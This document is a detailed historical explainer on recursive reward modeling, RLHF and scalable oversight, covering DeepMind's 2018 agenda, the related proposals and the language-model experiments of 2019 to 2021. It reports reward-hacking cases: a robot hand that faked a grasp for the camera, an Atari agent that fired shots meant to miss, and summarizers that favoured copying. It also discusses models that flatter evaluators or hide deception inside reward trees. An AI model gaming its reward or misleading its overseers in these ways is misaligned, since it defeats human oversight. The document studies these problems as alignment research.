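# From DeepMind's 2018 recursive reward modeling agenda to OpenAI's 2022 alignment plan

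## Training from human judgement, and where it stops working

Recursive reward modeling is a proposal for training AI systems on work that people cannot judge unaided. People use a system whose output they can still judge to help them judge the output of the next. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed it in November 2018 in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), published in August 2022 by DeepMind's competitor OpenAI, describes recursive reward modeling as the basis for OpenAI's main direction.

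Both documents build on a training method that researchers from the two organisations developed together in 2017. The method works as long as people can tell good output from bad, and both documents address what to do when people no longer can.

### Tasks without a score

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, the training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the total reward. The agent can learn without being shown what to do, but it needs a source of reward. Games have one built in, since an Atari game keeps a score and a game of Go has a winner.

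Most work has no built-in score. Leike and colleagues noted in the 2018 agenda that this is true of answering emails and running a business, where the goal exists only in the intentions of the person who wants the job done.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a reward written by hand to make a simulated robot do a backflip. The formula multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a sum in which height, joint movement and backward slide had separate weights. Writing it took two hours, and the robot flipped, though less gracefully than one that had learned from human feedback.

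A poorly specified reward can lead to worse results than a clumsy flip. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a list of five research problems about accidents in machine learning, describes an office-cleaning robot that earns reward whenever it sees no mess. Such a robot might disable its vision instead of cleaning. The reward formula captures most of what the designer wanted, but the training algorithm finds behavior that exploits what the formula leaves out.

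Copying a human expert avoids the need for the formula but requires an expert who can do the task, and people struggle to demonstrate how to move a body with many joints and an inhuman shape. A person could also score the agent's behaviour directly, moment by moment, but reinforcement learning may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying someone to watch all of it would be too expensive.

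### A model that predicts the judge

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) collected a small number of human judgements and trained a neural network, called the reward model, to predict the rest. Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains it to increase the reward that the model predicts. In the second, the software occasionally picks two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and a person says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they cannot be compared. The third trains the reward model to fit all the answers so far.

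The researchers asked for comparisons because people gave more consistent comparisons than absolute scores. Turning comparisons into a reward takes a little mathematics. The reward model assigns a number to each moment of a clip. Call the totals for the two clips R1 and R2. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is then

exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2))

Chess ratings work similarly, using the gap between two players' ratings to estimate who will win. If two options have equal totals, the predicted chance that the person chooses either one is 50%. A lead of 1 raises the chance for the leading option to about 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to about 95%. Training adjusts the numbers to make the person's actual choices probable.

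In practice, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random one time in ten, since people make mistakes even on obvious pairs. This keeps the predicted probability of either choice from going above 95%. They also trained several reward models at once and asked people about the pairs on which those models disagreed most. This way of choosing pairs was crude, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing them at random.

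The reward model learns what the person wants, and the agent learns how to get it. Researchers now call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### What the 2017 experiments found

The first tests used tasks with a score, which the researchers hid from the agent and kept for checking the result. Most of the judges were contractors who had read one or two sentences about each task. On eight simulated robotics tasks, an agent trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as one trained on the true score.

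Human judges made 5,500 comparisons for each of seven Atari games, and the results were uneven. In Enduro, a racing game, the agent trained on human feedback did better than the one trained on the game's score. An agent acting at random rarely overtakes a car and so rarely earns points, but the judges gave credit for any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, and the researchers suspected this was because short clips of the game are confusing to watch. Each human-feedback result comes from a single run, so small differences between them mean little.

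Collecting the feedback took little time or money. A comparison took three to five seconds, and an experiment took between half an hour and five hours of human time. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated that the labour cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote that the person had to review only around 0.1% of the agent's behaviour.

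The more interesting tests used tasks with no built-in score. The simulated robot learned its backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, and about 70 hours of simulated experience. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. In Enduro, the agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, although changes in scenery disrupted this behavior. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, so the results are weaker evidence that a layperson could teach such tasks.

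Training from human judgement is attractive because people can use it to train an agent to do things they cannot do themselves. This works where the evaluation premise holds, meaning that evaluating a result is easier than producing it. In the interview *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Leike remarked that ranking clips of backflips is a lot easier than doing one.

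### Looking right instead of being right

Two failures from 2017 look alike at first and have quite different causes.

In Pong, when the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any. The result was endless rallies, which anyone watching could recognize as a failure. As the agent's behaviour changed, it reached situations that the human comparisons didn't cover. Neural networks are bad at estimating their own uncertainty, as Leike explained to Wiblin and Harris, so the reward model kept assigning rewards with high confidence. The remedy was to keep asking people for comparisons throughout training.

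In the other failure, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The reward model had correctly predicted that the judges would approve, so more comparisons of the same kind would only have reinforced the trick. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge, and conceded that the algorithm is "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition" about what correct behaviour looks like.

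The researchers could make that repair because they could tell a fake grasp from a real one. Now suppose the task is to write a large program, and one candidate contains a bug no reviewer will find. The reviewers rate it as highly as a correct program. If it also reads more smoothly, they rate it higher, and training makes programs like it more likely. This can happen even if the model has no intention to deceive, because reinforcement learning raises predicted approval, and approval tracks quality only as far as the judges can assess it.

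In its 2022 plan, OpenAI called RLHF's reliance on human judgement a "fundamental limitation". It expected models to take on tasks that people would struggle to evaluate, such as finding every flaw in a large codebase or a scientific paper, and warned that models might learn to tell evaluators what they want to hear. This was mostly a forecast, as OpenAI acknowledged that people were still pretty good at evaluating what models did in 2022.

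In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk to other researchers, Leike drew the forecast as a graph. One line shows the difficulty of the tasks AI can take on, which rises as AI improves, while the other shows the hardest task a person can reliably evaluate, which stays roughly flat. RLHF should begin to fail around where the lines cross.

The evaluation premise does not solve this problem, because evaluating work can be easier than producing it and still be too hard to do reliably. Checking a hundred-thousand-line program may be far easier than writing it, but the reviewer may still miss a critical bug.

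### Scalable oversight

This problem is called scalable oversight, a term from Amodei and colleagues, who used it more narrowly in 2016. They meant the problem of training a system when a thorough evaluation takes too long to repeat for every training example. For instance, the best measure of a cleaning robot's work might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. The robot has to learn instead from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor, and these miss things. It should throw out a stray candy wrapper but put aside a stray phone, and it can only occasionally ask people whether they have lost anything.

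"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) suggested training a model to predict the reward in cases nobody had checked. The 2017 experiments, which also involved Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, took a similar approach using human comparisons. Christiano and colleagues estimated that a separate reward model reduced the amount of human interaction roughly a thousandfold. Human labour then cost about as much as computing, so they saw little to gain from reducing it further. For simulated robots and Atari games, the problem of scarce human feedback was well on its way to being solved.

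But the user who spends a few hours inspecting the office is assumed to reach the right verdict eventually. Saving time doesn't help with a task that the user would misjudge however long they spent on it. By 2022, the term "scalable oversight" had come to cover this harder case. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Askell and colleagues, 2022) defined it as the problem of supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires.

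In a 2023 interview with Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike used "scalable oversight" to mean a collection of techniques in which AI helps people evaluate difficult work. He described it as a natural continuation of RLHF. Researchers now use the term both for the problem of giving good feedback on tasks that people cannot easily evaluate and for the methods that might solve it.

The older worry about human time also remains. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) sets the 2016 and 2022 definitions side by side and reports no known literature on scaling human oversight itself to the volume of code and experiments that automated AI research produces.

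### The people who connect the two documents

Leike is the only person who co-wrote both the 2018 agenda and the 2022 plan. After a doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, he joined DeepMind, where he worked on the 2017 experiments with Miljan Martic and Shane Legg. The team's OpenAI members were Christiano, Amodei and Tom Brown. Martic and Legg then co-wrote the 2018 agenda with Leike, who went on to lead DeepMind's agent alignment team. According to the Future of Life Institute, his research there centred on recursive reward modeling.

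Jan Leike moved to OpenAI in early 2021, after four years at DeepMind, and was the first author of the 2022 plan. John Schulman, one of his two co-authors on the plan, had helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. Fortune (2024) quoted his complaint that safety there had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic, which Amodei had co-founded in 2021, and became co-leader of its Alignment Science team.

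## How recursive reward modeling was meant to work, 2018

In section 3.2 of their agenda, Leike and colleagues listed outputs that people struggle to judge, so the 2017 form of reward modeling would not work on them. Machine code is too technical for most readers, and a corporate network or a folded protein is too complex to understand. The internal activations of a neural network are numbers with no obvious meaning. Someone who introduces a new gene into an ecosystem may wait years to find out what it does.

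Recursive reward modeling keeps the training method of reward modeling but gives the judge an assistant, which the judge has already trained the same way on an easier task.

### The procedure

The user first trains an agent, A(1), by ordinary reward modeling on a task they can judge without help. Next they train a second agent, A(2), on a harder task, and A(1) helps them evaluate A(2)'s work. A(2) can then help them evaluate A(3)'s work, and so on.

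Within a step, training works as it did in the 2017 experiments, except that A(k-1) examines the work of A(k) and passes its findings to the user before the user gives feedback. The reward model learns to predict what the user decides with A(k-1)'s help, and A(k-1) never sets the reward itself.

Leike and colleagues wrote that the assistant might help the user by supplying relevant information, summarizing large quantities of data, or solving a sub-problem the user had separated out. It might also interpret the internals of the agent A(k), so that the user could judge how the agent reached its result as well as the result itself. Feedback on the agent's reasoning was optional, and they warned that it might be hard to give if the network was difficult to interpret.

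The agent being trained, A(k), and its assistant do different tasks. If the base task is writing a program, the assistance task might be helping a person find bugs in it. The assistance task has to be simpler and cover a narrower domain. If it were as hard as the base task, the user would already need an agent as capable as A(k) to train A(k).

Training the agents one after another is easiest to understand, but Leike and colleagues thought it might make more sense to train them all together. An assistant that has practised only on clumsy work may be of little help in assessing sophisticated work, and joint training would keep it practising on the work it has to assess. The agents could also share parameters, the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts, or even be copies of one agent playing different sides in an adversarial game.

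### A novel, a research paper and a computer chip

The agenda's main example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. With ordinary reward modeling, the user would have to read each novel in full before giving feedback on it. If the agent needed as many comparisons as the simulated robots of 2017, the user might have to read 1,400 novels.

In recursive reward modeling, the user first trains one or more assistants. Leike and colleagues described a single assistant with several duties, but the example is easier to follow with a separate assistant for each. One summarizes the plot, another checks spelling and grammar, a third summarizes how the characters develop, and a fourth assesses the flow of the prose.

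To train the plot helper, the user reads two summaries it has written of the same story and picks the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and the helper learns to write summaries that the reward model scores highly. The user trains the other helpers in the same way, by comparing the reports each one writes.

The novelist agent then writes two novels, and the helpers, which are trained on the user's opinions of their reports, report on both. The user reads the reports, perhaps looks at a few chapters, and picks the better novel. Another reward model learns to predict these choices and supplies the reward for training the novelist.

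Leike and colleagues argued that each helper's task is strictly simpler than writing a novel. It concerns one aspect of the book and requires much less text, and most educated people could do it.

In this example, though, the user has to know the plot to tell whether a summary of it is faithful, which seems to require reading the novel after all. The user could train the plot helper on books they have already read and hope that it does as well on new ones. Or they could train another helper to summarize single chapters, which are short enough to check, and use those summaries to judge the summary of the whole book. The second option is closer to the proposal's intent, since it applies the same method one level down.

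The other worked example is an agent that runs experiments and writes a research paper. The user trains another agent to review whether the experiments were done correctly, whether the results are novel and interesting, and whether the paper is clear and reports the results accurately. Leike's slides for *Scalable agent alignment* (2019) show this review as a checklist for an imaginary paper. The paper is well written and novel, its experiments are correct, and the question about proofs does not apply. The user combines these answers into a single thumbs-up.

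Leike and colleagues pointed to peer review as a sign that assessing research is often much easier than doing it. It often is, but peer reviewers rarely rerun the experiments, and many flawed papers get past them, so peer review is better evidence that assessment is easy than that it is reliable.

A third example, a hypothetical agent that designs computer chips, shows how someone would set up the recursion for a new task. Leike described it in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). Even an expert could not understand the whole design, but the user knows what matters in a chip, such as how fast it computes and how hot it gets, and can assign a helper to each.

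The helper for heat produces a document about the chip's thermal properties. If that document is too hard to judge, the user asks what would make such a document good and defines further helpers to assess those things. The user continues until they can do or judge every remaining task themselves. The user plans from the top down, but trains the lowest helpers first and moves up a level once satisfied with them. Finally, a single reward model learns to predict what the whole tree of people and helpers would conclude about a chip.

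In this version, A(k-1) stands for a whole layer of helpers. Leike expected a human expert to write the breakdown by hand, and guessed that recursion three to five levels deep would be enough for many tasks.

### The two assumptions

The agenda rests on two stated assumptions. The first is that machine learning can learn a user's intentions "to a sufficiently high accuracy". Leike and colleagues reasoned that most people manage to learn what others want, and that neural networks had already learned fuzzy concepts from labelled examples, such as the visual difference between a cat and a dog. They conceded that specially altered inputs could fool networks, and that networks did poorly on inputs unlike their training data. In their view these problems were relevant but did not contradict the assumption.

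The second premise is that evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the correct behaviour for "many tasks we want to solve", though not all. "Easier" could mean needing less labour or fewer insights, or something closer to its formal meaning in computer science.

Leike and colleagues gave an exception to their premise that judging an answer is easier than producing it. Suppose an agent is asked whether a large program contains a security hole and answers "no". Producing that answer takes one word, but judging it means searching the program, which the agent should have done already. The premise can fail whenever there are so few possible answers. They argued that it holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, because checking an explanation is typically easier than coming up with one. This helps if the user can tell a sound explanation from one that is merely persuasive, but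 they may need help with that judgement too.

The recursion relies on the evaluation premise at every level. If judging a chip is easier than designing one, the helpers that assist with judging have easier tasks than the designer. Judging their reports should be easier still, and so on down to something a person can judge alone. But the premise sets no minimum for how much easier each level has to be. If the difficulty falls only slightly at each level, the tree becomes very deep. If it stops falling while the tasks are still too hard for people, the tree never reaches a task a person can judge.

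Leike described a case to the Future of Life Institute where this might happen. An agent could write a book of moral philosophy, and helpers could report whether it was novel, interesting and intuitively sensible. But the user would also need to know whether the book had changed their values in the right direction, and Leike had no good way to evaluate that.

### A plan and its worst flaw

Leike and colleagues used an analogy with logic to explain the benefit of an assistant. A reader who found the analogy confusing asked about it in the comments on *New safety research agenda* (2018), Vika's post announcing the agenda on the online forum LessWrong. Leike replied with an example in which one agent proposes a plan and another names its largest weakness.

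Suppose a company wants to move its customer records to new servers. Agent A(2) proposes a plan. Its assistant A(1) looks for the worst flaw and reports that the plan deletes the old records before anyone has tested the new copy. The user might never have noticed this, but can easily check it and decide how much it matters. The user's opinion of the flaw trains A(1) to find real and serious ones. The user's opinion of the plan, now that they know about the flaw, trains A(2) to write better plans.

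To put this in logical notation, assume that every plan either passes or fails. Without an assistant, A(2) only has to find a plan that the user passes:

∃x φ(x)

This reads "there is an x such that φ(x) is true", where φ(x) means that the user passes plan x. A plan with a well-hidden flaw can satisfy it. With an assistant, φ(x, y) means that plan x passes after the user has considered flaw y, and A(2) has a harder job:

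∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

There must be a plan that withstands every objection anyone raises. The symbols ∃ ("there is") and ∀ ("for every") are called quantifiers. Each further level of recursion adds another quantifier, alternating between the two.

The user considers only one flaw, which is enough to judge the plan only if A(1) reliably finds the worst one. If A(1) misses the problem with the old records, the user approves the plan, as they would have without help.

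This example follows the agenda's numbering, in which A(2) proposes and A(1) assists. Leike's comment reverses the numbers, so A1 proposes and A2 criticizes. In 2022 OpenAI trained language models to write critiques that point out flaws to a human judge, much as the assistant does in this example.

The analogy came from Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, an OpenAI paper published six months before the agenda. They compared training methods with complexity classes, which sort computational problems by difficulty. The class P contains problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP contains problems whose solutions it can check quickly. One NP problem is to find a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Known algorithms can take exponentially long to find such a trip, but anyone can check a proposed one by tracing it. Learning from a person's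 judgements resembles NP, because the agent finds a solution and the person only has to check it.

Leike and colleagues used the comparison to support the idea that evaluation is often easier than production, since most experts believe that P and NP are different. They also suggested that recursive reward modeling could cover a very wide range of tasks, since practically every formal statement that mathematicians care about needs only a finite number of alternating quantifiers.

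Neither conclusion is strong evidence about chips or novels. If P and NP differ, some problems are harder to solve than to check, but this doesn't show that any particular human task is one of them. The checker in complexity theory is also an algorithm that never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues stressed that their complexity arguments were only analogies. Christiano wrote in the discussion under Vika's post that the analogy for recursive reward modeling was loose, because training does not find the best action at each step.

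### The argument by induction

The argument for trusting the last agent in the chain resembles a proof by induction, which establishes a statement for every whole number by showing that it is true of 1 and that whenever it is true of one number, it is also true of the next. Here the statement is that an agent does what the user intends. It is true of A(1) because the user could judge that agent's work unaided. If it is true of A(k-1), then A(k-1) helps the user honestly and competently, so the user judges A(k) correctly, and training produces an A(k) that also does what the user intends.

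According to Leike and colleagues, this argument holds only if a single step of reward modeling with good feedback produces an aligned agent, and if errors do not build up without limit from one step to the next. They devoted a separate section to five challenges that could prevent a single step from working.

In mathematical induction, each step is proved exactly, so no error carries over to the next, but a trained agent is only approximately right. Leike explained to the Future of Life Institute that if the lowest helpers learn from slightly inaccurate rewards, the helpers above them may learn from even less accurate ones. Human mistakes would introduce errors even if the machine learning were perfect. The agenda suggests ways to reduce these errors, such as using several agents together or training agents to look for mistakes and counteract them. In late 2019, Leike said his team had not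 done much work on the question.

Even with reliable helpers, a step can fail because the user forgot to ask for a helper it needed. The agenda requires the breakdown of an evaluation to cover every aspect, because A(k) might push any neglected one in an arbitrary direction. If the helpers for a chip report on speed and heat but not manufacturing cost, training will favour a faster chip however expensive it is, even though the user's verdicts are all reasonable given those reports.

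Leike and colleagues hoped to use recursive reward modeling on this problem as well, with one agent proposing how to divide up the evaluation and another pointing out what the first had left out. Real-world results could also provide feedback on a proposed breakdown. By the 2019 interview, Leike regarded agents that propose breakdowns as something for the very far future, since an expert could write the breakdowns by hand until the tasks became much harder. Until then, the completeness of a breakdown would depend on the expert.

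The user's role shrinks as k increases. Leike and colleagues compared the arrangement to a company where managers assess their staff and set their pay, other teams help with the assessments, and the managers' bosses judge them by how their teams perform. The user can step in at any level to teach employees their jobs, teach managers to assess them, or instruct the chief executive. But at higher levels the user's feedback becomes coarser, and the user leaves more of the details to agents they have come to trust.

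The choice between separate and shared agents matters because the inductive argument starts each step with an assistant that the user already has reason to trust. If copies of one network act as both assistant and trainee, and the user trains both at once, there is no already trusted assistant to start from. The argument therefore applies less directly to shared agents, which Leike and colleagues considered more practical, than to separate ones.

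### Iterated amplification, expert reasoning and debate

Two related proposals had come out of OpenAI earlier in 2018. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, October 2018) described iterated amplification. A person splits a hard question into subquestions, has copies of an AI model answer them, and combines their answers. This team should do better than one copy does alone. The model then learns to match the team's answers, which makes it a better assistant. The team can then answer harder questions, and the process repeats.

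Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest distance between two points in a network. A hand-written algorithm took the person's place and split up the questions. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained directly on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, while direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers. The result shows that the loop can be stable, but as the researchers acknowledged, it provides no evidence that people can split up realistic tasks, because an algorithm did the splitting.

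In these experiments the model learned by copying the team's answers. For many important applications, Christiano and colleagues expected to learn a reward function from the assisted person instead, and then train the model to maximize it. This is very close to recursive reward modeling, which Leike and colleagues described as an instance of iterated amplification that uses reward modeling as the training step.

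Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, compared recursive reward modeling with training a model to imitate a person who consults the model. If the imitation is perfect, the result amounts to an enormous tree of people consulting people. Its behavior may be hard to predict, but it consists entirely of humans. With recursive reward modeling, the tree also contains agents that have each learned to maximize a reward, and some of them might be deceptive. Hubinger called it "a very open question" whether this tree would be aligned. But its agents can come up with ideas that no human would have, and people only have to give feedback on the work, not demonstrate it.

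The agenda similarly contrasts recursive reward modeling with imitating expert reasoning, in which a model learns to reason in the steps an expert would take. To estimate how many pineapples there are in Denmark, the system might break the question into how many people live there, how many pineapples each eats in a year, and how long shops and households store them. Leike and colleagues thought this approach aimed for systems that were easier to interpret and trust, but they doubted that it would always compete economically with recursive reward modeling, where the agent can use whatever method works.

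People confused the two schemes from the start. The LessWrong reader who asked about the logical notation had imagined an agent splitting the sum 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 into smaller sums. Leike answered that this sounded like imitating expert reasoning. In recursive reward modeling, the agent can do the task in any way, and the user splits up only the evaluation.

Because of this difference, Rohin Shah, who summarized the agenda in the Alignment Newsletter, considered the method less recursive than related methods. In iterated amplification, a question breaks down into more questions, so one question-answering model can serve at every level. Evaluating a novel, however, breaks down into summarizing its plot and checking its grammar, which are different kinds of work. The chip example shows that the recursion can still go several levels deep, but somebody has to design new tasks at each level. Shah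 also doubted that the method would suit slow tasks, such as teaching mathematics to children, which take days or months to produce anything to evaluate. About a year later, he wrote in the newsletter that he had become more optimistic, mainly because he now saw more value in methods for training AI to do specific tasks.

In the version of debate that Irving and colleagues proposed, two agents answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which agent said more that was true and useful, and each agent is trained to win. If one agent recommends a holiday in Bali, the other can object that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the first can reply that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge follows this one line of argument and doesn't need a list of every consideration. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting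 a lie.

Irving and colleagues tested a simple version of debate with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that could see only six pixels of each image, and the debaters chose which pixels to reveal. The debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Leike and colleagues found the result promising, but asked whether the central claim would hold for statements that are hard to fact-check, and whether people could judge debaters who surpassed them at persuasion and deception.

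An assistant trained to find the worst flaw in a plan is nearly a debater. Leike acknowledged the similarity in his forum reply, but said that in recursive reward modeling the verdict need not be pass or fail, the person is more closely involved, and the work need not be text. Most of the help described in the agenda also isn't adversarial. An assistant that summarizes a plot, for example, has no opponent to expose a bad summary.

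### Wei Dai's question

In the first comment under Vika's post, Wei Dai asked whether DeepMind's agenda was a subset of Christiano's, since an earlier post by Christiano had already proposed applying reward modeling recursively. If so, he was glad that Christiano's ideas would get more resources, but disappointed that DeepMind probably wouldn't soon produce a more promising or at least independent approach.

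Leike replied that he was "not entirely sure". While developing recursive reward modeling, his team had understood amplification quite differently, as the imitation of expert reasoning. By the time of the exchange, he saw it as a broad framework that included debate, recursive reward modeling and even the Go program AlphaGo, and what the framework excluded was no longer obvious to him. He passed the question on to Christiano.

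Christiano described iterated amplification as a general framework with two parts. Amplification makes an agent more capable, for example by letting a person use many copies of it. Distillation trains a new, efficient agent to match the stronger system. The process repeats, in the hope that both parts preserve alignment. Christiano wrote that recursive reward modeling fits this framework, though he understood that DeepMind had "arrived at [it] mostly independently". He corrected Leike about debate, which does not obviously have this two-part form. Still, he and Irving considered the two approaches nearly equivalent, in that probably both would work or neither would.

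The recursive idea was not new in November 2018, and Leike and colleagues did not present it as an isolated invention. Their contribution was more in applying it to agents that act in the world, with people judging outcomes, and in setting out the obstacles as research problems. Because recursive reward modeling overlaps with iterated amplification, the two share risks. If people cannot divide hard evaluations into manageable parts, both approaches face a serious problem.

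Wei Dai also argued in the same discussion that a user's judgement may be sound in familiar circumstances but become unreliable when an AI system greatly changes them. Leike agreed that this problem was important but placed it outside the agenda, which concerned aligning one agent with one user. Wei Dai doubted that the two problems could be separated. He argued that many people would hesitate to call an agent aligned if it faithfully followed a person's preferences into situations where those preferences no longer made sense.

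### A proposal without an experiment

Leike and colleagues wrote that success was not guaranteed and that nobody should read the agenda as a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out. The agenda listed research questions whose answers would show whether reward modeling could scale. They described the research direction as "shovel-ready", meaning that experiments could begin at once, but the projects they had in mind mostly concerned ordinary reward modeling in games and simulated environments.

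Thirteen months later, Leike told the Future of Life Institute that recursive reward modeling was still "only in the idea stage". Few tasks were suitable for testing it. A good one had to be too hard for people to evaluate directly, since otherwise they would not need helpers, but easy enough for the agents of 2019 to learn.

Leike considered chess as an artificial test. The researchers could pretend that no program knew the rules for winning and ask an amateur to recognize checkmate. A helper agent would make this much easier by colouring the squares under threat. The experiment might show how well an agent learns from a judge who sometimes makes mistakes, but Leike thought there were easier ways to study that. The result would also not impress anyone, because computers already played chess extremely well.

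In the same interview, Leike contrasted his approach with those of OpenAI and Ought, a research organization that studied how to break reasoning into smaller tasks. Those groups concentrated on systems that answer questions and on fine-tuning language models. Leike wanted to train agents that take sequences of actions in the world, because he expected people to build such agents.

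## Language models and the book summary experiment, 2019 to 2021

When Leike described recursive reward modeling to the Future of Life Institute in December 2019, his team at DeepMind had no recursive experiments to report. They were working on ordinary reward modeling, the single step the recursion repeats. Leike thought a good time to try the recursion would be when researchers were running out of tasks that people could judge directly.

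A single step of reward modeling still had loopholes. In the Atari game Hero, the player earns points by shooting spiders with a laser. One agent learned to stand close to a spider, start shooting and then turn around so that the shot missed. The reward model predicted a hit and gave the reward anyway, and the agent could repeat this indefinitely. Leike's remedy was a familiar one, to collect more human feedback during training.

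That week, DeepMind (2019) also published work on the single step. It described ReQueST, a method that trains a reward model to detect unsafe situations without the agent having to visit them. The researchers tested it with simulated users on a simple navigation task and a car-racing game.

DeepMind seems not to have published any experiment with the recursive part. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), which Leike co-authored, lists earlier attempts to train models by splitting up tasks. The list includes tests on simple algorithmic problems and some single-step work on question answering, but no test of recursive reward modeling.

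"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback", a 2021 OpenAI paper that Leike co-wrote, is the closest thing to a test of recursive reward modeling from these years. It used language models instead of the game-playing agents that Leike had wanted to train in 2019.

### From games to text

A language model is trained on a very large collection of writing to predict the next piece of text, and can then write text of its own. Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) explains how language models changed the outlook for alignment. A few years earlier, training agents from scratch in games had seemed the likely route to very capable AI. Such agents would know little about people, and researchers would have to teach them what people care about. Language models already learn a good deal of this from their training text.

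Language models also suit schemes in which an AI system helps a human judge. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, argued that amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling all require people and models to communicate, and that people communicate complex ideas in natural language. They did not think language models were ready for the full schemes. As a first step, their experiments at OpenAI applied the 2017 method to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters.

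In the easier experiments, the model continued a passage from a novel, and people chose the best of four continuations. Some judges looked for the most "positive and happy" text and others for the most vividly descriptive. Nobody could write an exact formula for either goal, but 5,000 choices were enough to train a model whose text judges preferred to the original model's in 88% of cases for happiness and 86% for description. They also preferred it 77% of the time to text from a model trained to score well on an automatic classifier of positive and negative product reviews.

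Training on a reward model alone produced gibberish, such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the model strayed too far from how it originally wrote:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here x is the passage and y is the continuation. The reward model's score is r, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The fraction compares how likely the trained model π and the original model ρ are to write y. If training has made a continuation ten times as likely, the penalty is about 2.3β. The model can still move towards what the judges like, but it is penalised for text that the original model would hardly ever write.

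Summarization went less well. After training on 60,000 human choices, the model became what the researchers called a "smart copier", though it did learn to skip irrelevant introductions. It copied whole sentences 71% of the time when summarizing posts from the discussion site Reddit and 98% of the time for news articles. Judges preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news, but they slightly preferred the first three sentences of the original text to the model's summaries.

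Copying did make the summaries more accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each source, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries were accurate, compared with 6 of each from the original model. The instructions told judges to penalize inaccuracy and did not mention copying, but the researchers suspected that some judges looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. If so, the model learned to copy because those judges favored it. This is the same kind of failure as the robot hand that only appeared to grasp its object, except that the judges could have caught this one by checking more carefully.

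### A fuzzy goal learned properly

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) fixed much of this by collecting comparisons in large batches, which made problems easier to notice, and by giving the judges detailed instructions, regular feedback and a chat room for questions. On a sample of comparisons, judges agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, so the judges were about as close to the researchers' idea of a good summary as the task allowed.

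Training on about 65,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries produced much better results. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only to imitate human summaries. Some of the improvement came from writing longer summaries, but after the researchers corrected for length, people still preferred the summaries of their 6.7-billion-parameter model about 65% of the time. That model also wrote good summaries of news articles, which it had not been trained to summarize.

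The reward model's scores reflected a summary's content as well as its style. When the researchers swapped the people's roles in a summary, so that the wrong person did what the post described, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. But as training pushed the predicted reward higher, summaries improved at first and then got worse. Eventually, the summaries with higher scores were the ones people liked less.

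Leike later called this work the first convincing demonstration that RLHF works on language models and can optimize "fuzzy and somewhat ambiguous" goals. The 2018 agenda had assumed that models could learn such goals. Now researchers had trained a model to pursue one at a reasonable scale, and people confirmed that the results were better.

A Reddit post, however, is short enough for the judge to read. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they were particularly interested in tasks where people cannot easily evaluate the output, and suggested training models to help people evaluate it quickly and accurately. Summarization was a convenient task for trying this because people can judge summaries and also use them to judge other work. A person who has good summaries of all the chapters can, to some extent, judge a summary of the whole book without having read the book.

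### A tree of summaries

Jeff Wu and colleagues published their book summary experiment in September 2021. Leike and Christiano managed the team. Wu, one of the two lead researchers, was later third author on the 2022 alignment plan.

Summarizing books partly solved the problem Leike had described in 2019, of finding a task that was too hard to judge directly but easy enough for existing models. Judging a summary of a novel properly requires reading the novel, which took labelers (people paid to write and compare summaries) more than 12 hours on average. Writing a summary took them more than another hour. Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting feedback this way would cost over 50 times more per data point than their method did. The labour that produced about 100,000 of their demonstrations and comparisons would have covered at most 2,000 books.

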